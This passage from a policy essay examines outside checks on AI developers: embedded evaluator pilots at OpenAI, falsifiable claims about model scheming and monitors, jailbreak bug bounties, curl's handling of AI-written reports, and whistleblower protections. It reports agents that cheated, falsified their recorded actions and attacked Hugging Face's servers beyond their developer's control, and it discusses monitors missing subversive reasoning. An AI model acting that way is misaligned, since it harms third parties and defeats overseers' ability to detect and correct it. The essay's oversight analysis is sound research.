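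| Goodfire | What models' internal workings show about problems in training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far (training by reward), including failures its own monitors may have missed |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, which makes its assessment the closest of the four to a police patrol. Goodfire's work looks least like an independent check. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such work may well make models safer, but an outside overseer should not count it as a second opinion.

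Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of the terms. The table compares them with earlier terms and with the open letter's conditions.

| | Contracts published in 2025 | August investigation | Transluce's pilot | Open letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early versions of models; sometimes their reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, message-board data and nine researchers | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Same as senior staff |
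| Power over publication | OpenAI approves in writing | OpenAI may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Time-limited redactions for listed reasons |
| Terms of the work | Confidential | Public in outline | Public | Public |
| Payment | Offered; never tied to results | None, apart from free model use | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Never tied to results |

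The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If it had applied in August, the investigators could not have published their findings about the model behind about 95 percent of the attackers. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company can read them. But the public and other companies will see only the findings about models that OpenAI has released.

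OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides whether to grant further requests for access. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers. Publishing this list should discourage unreasonable refusals, and it gives readers grounds for an adverse inference when OpenAI refuses.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Other researchers made the same complaint about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects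 to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Suppose one of the dozen employees who know about the fortieth test wanted to mention it. Unless OpenAI had already approved that employee, the company would find out before the employee could discuss the test in any substance, and many people in that position would say nothing.

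Apollo may publish information from conversations with approved employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. An employee's remark would still be useful, because Apollo could then ask for the log. If OpenAI refused to confirm the remark, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Readers could infer more from the refusal if Apollo could also reveal what the remark was about.

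The fortieth test might not come up in any of the four assessments. It concerned customers who ask for help with a crime, and OpenAI says the first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Embedding evaluators in the company does not help with a problem they are not assigned to examine.

### Claims for evaluators to disprove

An evaluator with six weeks or four months needs a way to decide where to look. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. The developer has to commit to claims that could turn out to be wrong, and someone with access to its records looks for evidence against them. Clymer and colleagues' proposal for a risk case assigns similar roles, but a critic outside the company might not be able to see its logs.

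For *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims. The OpenAI pilot is based on these claims, with slightly different wording.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks in which a model scored well by evading its controls |
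| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A test in which the model tries to disable a monitor |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | One log of such an attempt |
| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Known examples that the monitors miss |

*The examples in the second column are illustrations, not Apollo's own list.*

A claim that something never happened is hard to verify, though a single counterexample disproves it. Suppose a model has carried out a million internal tasks and attempted subversion in ten of them. An evaluator who reads 10,000 logs at random has about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of the ten. The evaluator will therefore probably rely on automated monitors to pick out suspicious logs, so confidence in the third claim depends on the fourth.

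The August investigation offers limited support for the fourth claim. The agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, even though they worked hard to falsify their recorded actions. Yet hundreds of agents exchanged messages for days, and readable reasoning protects a company only if someone reads it in time.

In October, Apollo wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but for the pilot, both Apollo and OpenAI use the word "detectable". This is a weaker claim, because a company could satisfy it with working monitors that are switched off. The change may be accidental, since OpenAI also describes the pilot as an assessment of whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour, but Apollo should make clear in its report which claim it tested.

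The design also focuses the evaluator on what the developer has claimed. If a company makes no claim about attacks spread over several conversations, the evaluator has nothing to falsify on that subject. Apollo reduces this risk by naming the four claims itself instead of letting each developer choose. A regulator could do the same for other dangers, much as it might publish a list of required tests.

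### Trade secrets and the next invitation

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect some of what evaluators see. The August investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited them to publishing thirty to protect its intellectual property, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the unreleased model was trained and used. Competitors might well learn from such details, and a company that expected them to become public would be less willing to give evaluators access.

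Redactions require readers to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence. The first page of the August report states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text says so. A busy official can find that statement quickly, and it would have been awkward for OpenAI if the investigators had been unable to include it. Apollo has secured a similar right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms discourage excessive secrecy, but readers still can't see what was removed. An official with legal power to read the unredacted report could check whether the company was using redactions fairly.

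The investigators thought OpenAI had set an "excellent precedent" by bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way. They have a good case, since OpenAI answered their questions, more than quadrupled the number of transcripts after they objected to the first set, and let them publish findings that embarrassed it. If they had spent months negotiating a stricter agreement, the staff involved might have moved on to other work before the investigators arrived.

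METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting anyone in after an incident. Wijk and colleagues write that these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They had turned down OpenAI's money, so the pressure came from the value of future access.

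In November, OpenAI invited METR back, which suggests that an unflattering report need not end the relationship. Outsiders can't tell whether a harsher report would have ended it. Transluce will soon face the same uncertainty. Its six-week assessment ends in mid-January, and it hopes to begin a fuller one, with broader access, in early 2027, so it will be writing up the first while the details of the second are still open.

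The open letter calls for protection against retaliation, but a company can decline to renew a pilot without giving a reason, so retaliation would be hard to prove. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for starting the programme voluntarily, but because it is voluntary, nobody can force OpenAI to continue it.

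## Bug bounties, whistleblowers and other volunteered reports

An AI company can decline to invite an evaluator back, but it can't stop outsiders from finding faults in its products. Its employees also know things that no evaluator has asked about. Some organisations pay outsiders to report faults, and some laws protect insiders who report them.

### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty, or reward for reporting flaws in a product, usually works in six steps.

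| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The organisation lists the products and kinds of flaw that qualify | The organisation |
| Legal permission | It promises not to take action against people who follow its rules | The organisation |
| Report | The finder describes the flaw and how to reproduce it | The finder |
| Triage | Staff check whether the flaw is real and how serious it is | The organisation, often after talking to the finder |
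| Payment | The finder receives a reward, which usually depends on severity | The organisation |
| Publication | The organisation describes the flaw, usually after fixing it | Mostly the organisation |

Someone who finds a flaw must produce evidence of it and convince the organisation that it matters. If they fail, the product stays on sale.

The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data in billions of devices, ran a bug bounty for more than six years. Its founder describes how the project handled reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). By September 2025, curl had received almost 600 reports, and three or four more were arriving each week. Seven experienced maintainers of the code usually replied within an hour, then spent hours or days checking the claim. They dismissed most reports. When a report described a real vulnerability, they agreed on its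 severity with the finder, wrote a fix and published an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The CVE programme's appeals process makes it hard for curl to suppress a real vulnerability. If curl refuses to give it an entry, somebody else will, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. In a bounty without such an appeal, the company makes the final decision on reports about its own product.

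A bounty pays people for demonstrating flaws, so one that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a product has none. Suppose a product has a 50 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and participants would find such a flaw 60 percent of the time. If they report nothing, the chance that the product has one falls to about 29 percent. If the bounty's scope excluded such flaws and nobody looked for them, the chance stays at 50 percent. When a bounty finds nothing, an overseer therefore needs to know what it covered, how many people took part and how hard they tried.

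### Bounties on AI safeguards

AI companies have offered bounties for *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to answer a whole range of requests its safeguards should block. The programmes below mostly concern biological and chemical misuse.

| Programme | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 onwards | Defeat a preset biosafety challenge on GPT-5.6 or GPT-5.5 | $50,000 |
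| OpenAI, April 2026 | Use one prompt to make GPT-5.5 answer five biosafety questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Use one prompt to make GPT-5 answer ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Use one prompt to make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Find a universal jailbreak in safeguards it had not yet released | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden queries | $15,000 |

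In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward. Applicants go through a selection process and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Doubles Biosecurity Bug Bounty to $50K Amid AI Safety Concerns* (2026). The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI to learn what participants find.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reserved the full prize for the first person to succeed, though it allowed smaller awards. If 50 equally skilled people compete for $25,000, with a 50% chance that one of them wins, each can expect $250 on average for what may be weeks of work. Many entrants on those terms are probably curious, worried about the risk or hoping to build a reputation.

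Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of the company's classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. None of them got the model to answer all ten forbidden queries with a single technique, known as a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for about a week. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the prototype refused too many harmless requests and Anthropic had changed the later version to refuse fewer. Still, a regulator who had seen only the first result could easily have concluded that nobody could break the classifiers.

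Anthropic also measured how often jailbreaks succeeded, and the first version of its classifiers cut that rate from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. An overseer can compare such a rate with a limit in a safety case, whereas a successful bounty report shows only that some attack works.

These bounties would probably not have revealed the fortieth test. The GPT-5.5 challenge was about biology and accepted only a single prompt in a new chat, while the fortieth test involved requests for help with hacking over several conversations. Narrow rules make it easier to judge who has won. But a company that already knows about a weakness can also set the rules to exclude it, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had done so.

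### Permission to look for flaws

People who test AI models outside a bounty programme may break the company's terms of service. The company can suspend their accounts and may be able to sue them. Longpre and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these risks discourage independent research. They ask companies for two commitments. A *legal safe harbour* would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A *technical safe harbour* would protect their accounts, for instance by letting universities approve researchers in advance or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

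A company may reasonably object that it can't tell a researcher from a criminal trying the same attack. Requiring university approval would help, but it would exclude capable people without an institutional affiliation.

Companies adopted parts of the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic safety research and research on model vulnerabilities. Anthropic and Meta also offered some protection, but at the time they reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That condition is riskiest for researchers with embarrassing findings, because the company has a motive to doubt their intentions.

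*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) adds that a flaw in one model often affects others, yet researchers have no simple way to tell every affected developer. It proposes standard report forms, company programmes that accept reports of more than conventional security flaws, and a centre that would pass reports to everyone affected. Someone who discovered the attack behind the fortieth test could then report it once, and rival developers could not later say they had never heard of it. The centre would need enough staff to sort the reports, and curl's experience suggests this could be difficult.

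### When reports arrive faster than people can read them

During 2025 and early 2026, people sent the curl project many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. It received seven reports in one sixteen-hour stretch in January, none of which described a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. A maintainer may need hours to refute a convincing fake that took little effort to generate.

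According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg tried other remedies before ending the bounty at the end of January. When curl asked people to declare whether they had used AI, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning offenders didn't work well because they could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat.

Fewer reports came in at first, though Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 12 February 2026 that some were still worthless. But by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Almost every reporter still used AI, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), but the reports were now mostly very good.

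Ending the bounty probably doesn't explain the improvement. AI tools were getting better quickly, and curl twice changed the website it used for reports in those months. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

Valid vulnerability reports overwhelmed curl's maintainers more than false ones had, because a maintainer can close a false report but has to fix a real flaw, look for similar ones nearby and write a public notice. The maintainers took July 2026 off from vulnerability reports. They came back refreshed, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while", though it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026, about ten new reports were by then arriving each day.

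Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post reports of low or medium severity on a public website and to send only serious ones privately. Anyone can help assess a public report. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that if the maintainers decide a report describes no vulnerability, an outsider can persuade them to reconsider. Critics can see which public reports curl has dismissed as well as which it has accepted. Attackers can also see the unfixed flaws, a risk Stenberg accepts only for the less serious ones.

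### Filtering reports without losing the good ones

An organisation could ask for a deposit and return it only if the report is useful. Let *R* be the reward for a valid report and *d* the deposit. Leaving aside the effort of writing it, someone who cares only about money will file a report if the chance that it is valid exceeds

*d*/(*R* + *d*).

With a $500 reward and a $25 deposit that is lost if the report is rejected, a reporter can expect to gain only if the chance of acceptance is above about 5 percent. A $100 deposit raises that threshold to about 17 percent. Even a small deposit might therefore deter people who submit AI output without checking it. But curl no longer pays rewards, so a reporter who had to leave a deposit there could only lose money, and few people would risk that to help a stranger's project. An organisation that keeps the deposits from rejected reports also has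 a reason to reject more reports.

Ranking reporters by their track record avoids charging honest newcomers but makes them wait, because new accounts have to start at the back of the queue. Otherwise, anyone with a bad record could simply open a new account. An employee with the log of the fortieth test has probably never filed a report before, so a regulator using this ranking would read that report last.

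Software can also run the demonstration attached to a report and check whether the flaw appears. This has become more practical because AI-written reports now often include a good demonstration, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). But AI is still bad at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is. Anthropic recently scanned curl's code with AI and reported 45 findings. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers classified five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining finding was backwards, so following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

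A program that made similar mistakes while sorting reports could discard a good one without anybody noticing. It seems best to let software reject only reports whose demonstration fails, and to have people read a random sample of the rejected reports. Insiders' tips need a separate queue, because a leaked test log may not come with a demonstration to run.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17 percent, journalists 13 percent and industry regulators 13 percent. Auditors exposed 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, 7 percent. Auditors and the SEC, the two bodies that investors might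 expect to find fraud, together exposed about as many cases as employees did.

This pattern arises partly because employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, while many investors see only what a company publishes.

Rewards also seem to encourage people to report. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. These suits are especially common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

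Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the larger rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits, whereas curl received a flood of fake reports. Suing takes time and usually a lawyer, which discourages weak claims much as a deposit would.

In 82 percent of the cases that named an employee who spoke up, that person said the company had responded by firing them, forcing them to quit or significantly changing their responsibilities.

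The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same researchers, estimated that about two-thirds of frauds normally stay hidden. They looked at companies that had to change auditors after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, because the extra scrutiny brought old frauds to light.

### Protection without a reward

California's SB 53 protects AI employees from retaliation if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it offers them no share of any fine. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous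 internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

The act divides the burden of persuasion in the employee's favour. An employee who sues must first show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. This division is sensible because the company holds most of the records of why it dismissed someone.

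An employee who sent the attorney general the log of the fortieth test might still not qualify for protection. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer can't easily tell whether the failed safeguard could contribute to harm on that scale. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees and more kinds of lawbreaking, but leaving a test out of a file may not be illegal. SB 53 also doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee may report to.

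### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune of a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons for the firings (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety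 researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason given was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

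Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also deny leaking information about a new model to the press.

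Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence, because OpenAI has not published what its investigation found and the letter gives only one side. Employers often keep personnel matters confidential even when they have a strong case, so OpenAI's silence about the details is only weak evidence against it. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone can break a rule about information while doing useful safety work. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. If so, it may have been hard for Korbak to know what was allowed.

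Whichever account is right, other employees may become more cautious. If they don't know which messages to METR were unacceptable, they can reduce their risk of dismissal only by sending fewer. OpenAI could explain how its staff may work with outside safety groups, as requested in the letter, without discussing the three cases. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four groups OpenAI admitted in November.

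### Omissions that nobody reports

Outsiders can discover a flaw if they can trigger it themselves or if it harms them. For example, bounty participants can attack a released model, and Hugging Face noticed an attack on its own servers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which accuses OpenAI of inadequate monitoring, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it.

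Usually only insiders can report that a company withheld a test result, or that a model misbehaved without affecting anyone outside the company. But the few employees who know about a test may not realize that its result was withheld. They may never see the file that the company submits to the regulator, and could reasonably assume that it includes the result. The regulator could publish the titles of the tests in each file, without the results, so that these employees could notice if a test is missing.

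Some people who know about a flaw would rather not report it. Someone who discovers a jailbreak may want to keep using it. An employee with $2 million in company shares would lose $100,000 if a report of a dangerous flaw lowered the share price by 5 percent.

If the company never runs a test, its employees have no result to leak. An employee who proposed the test and was turned down can report only a suspicion. An outsider could run the test on a released model, but would have to think of it first. The company would pay a bounty for the result only if it had included that kind of attack in the bounty's scope.
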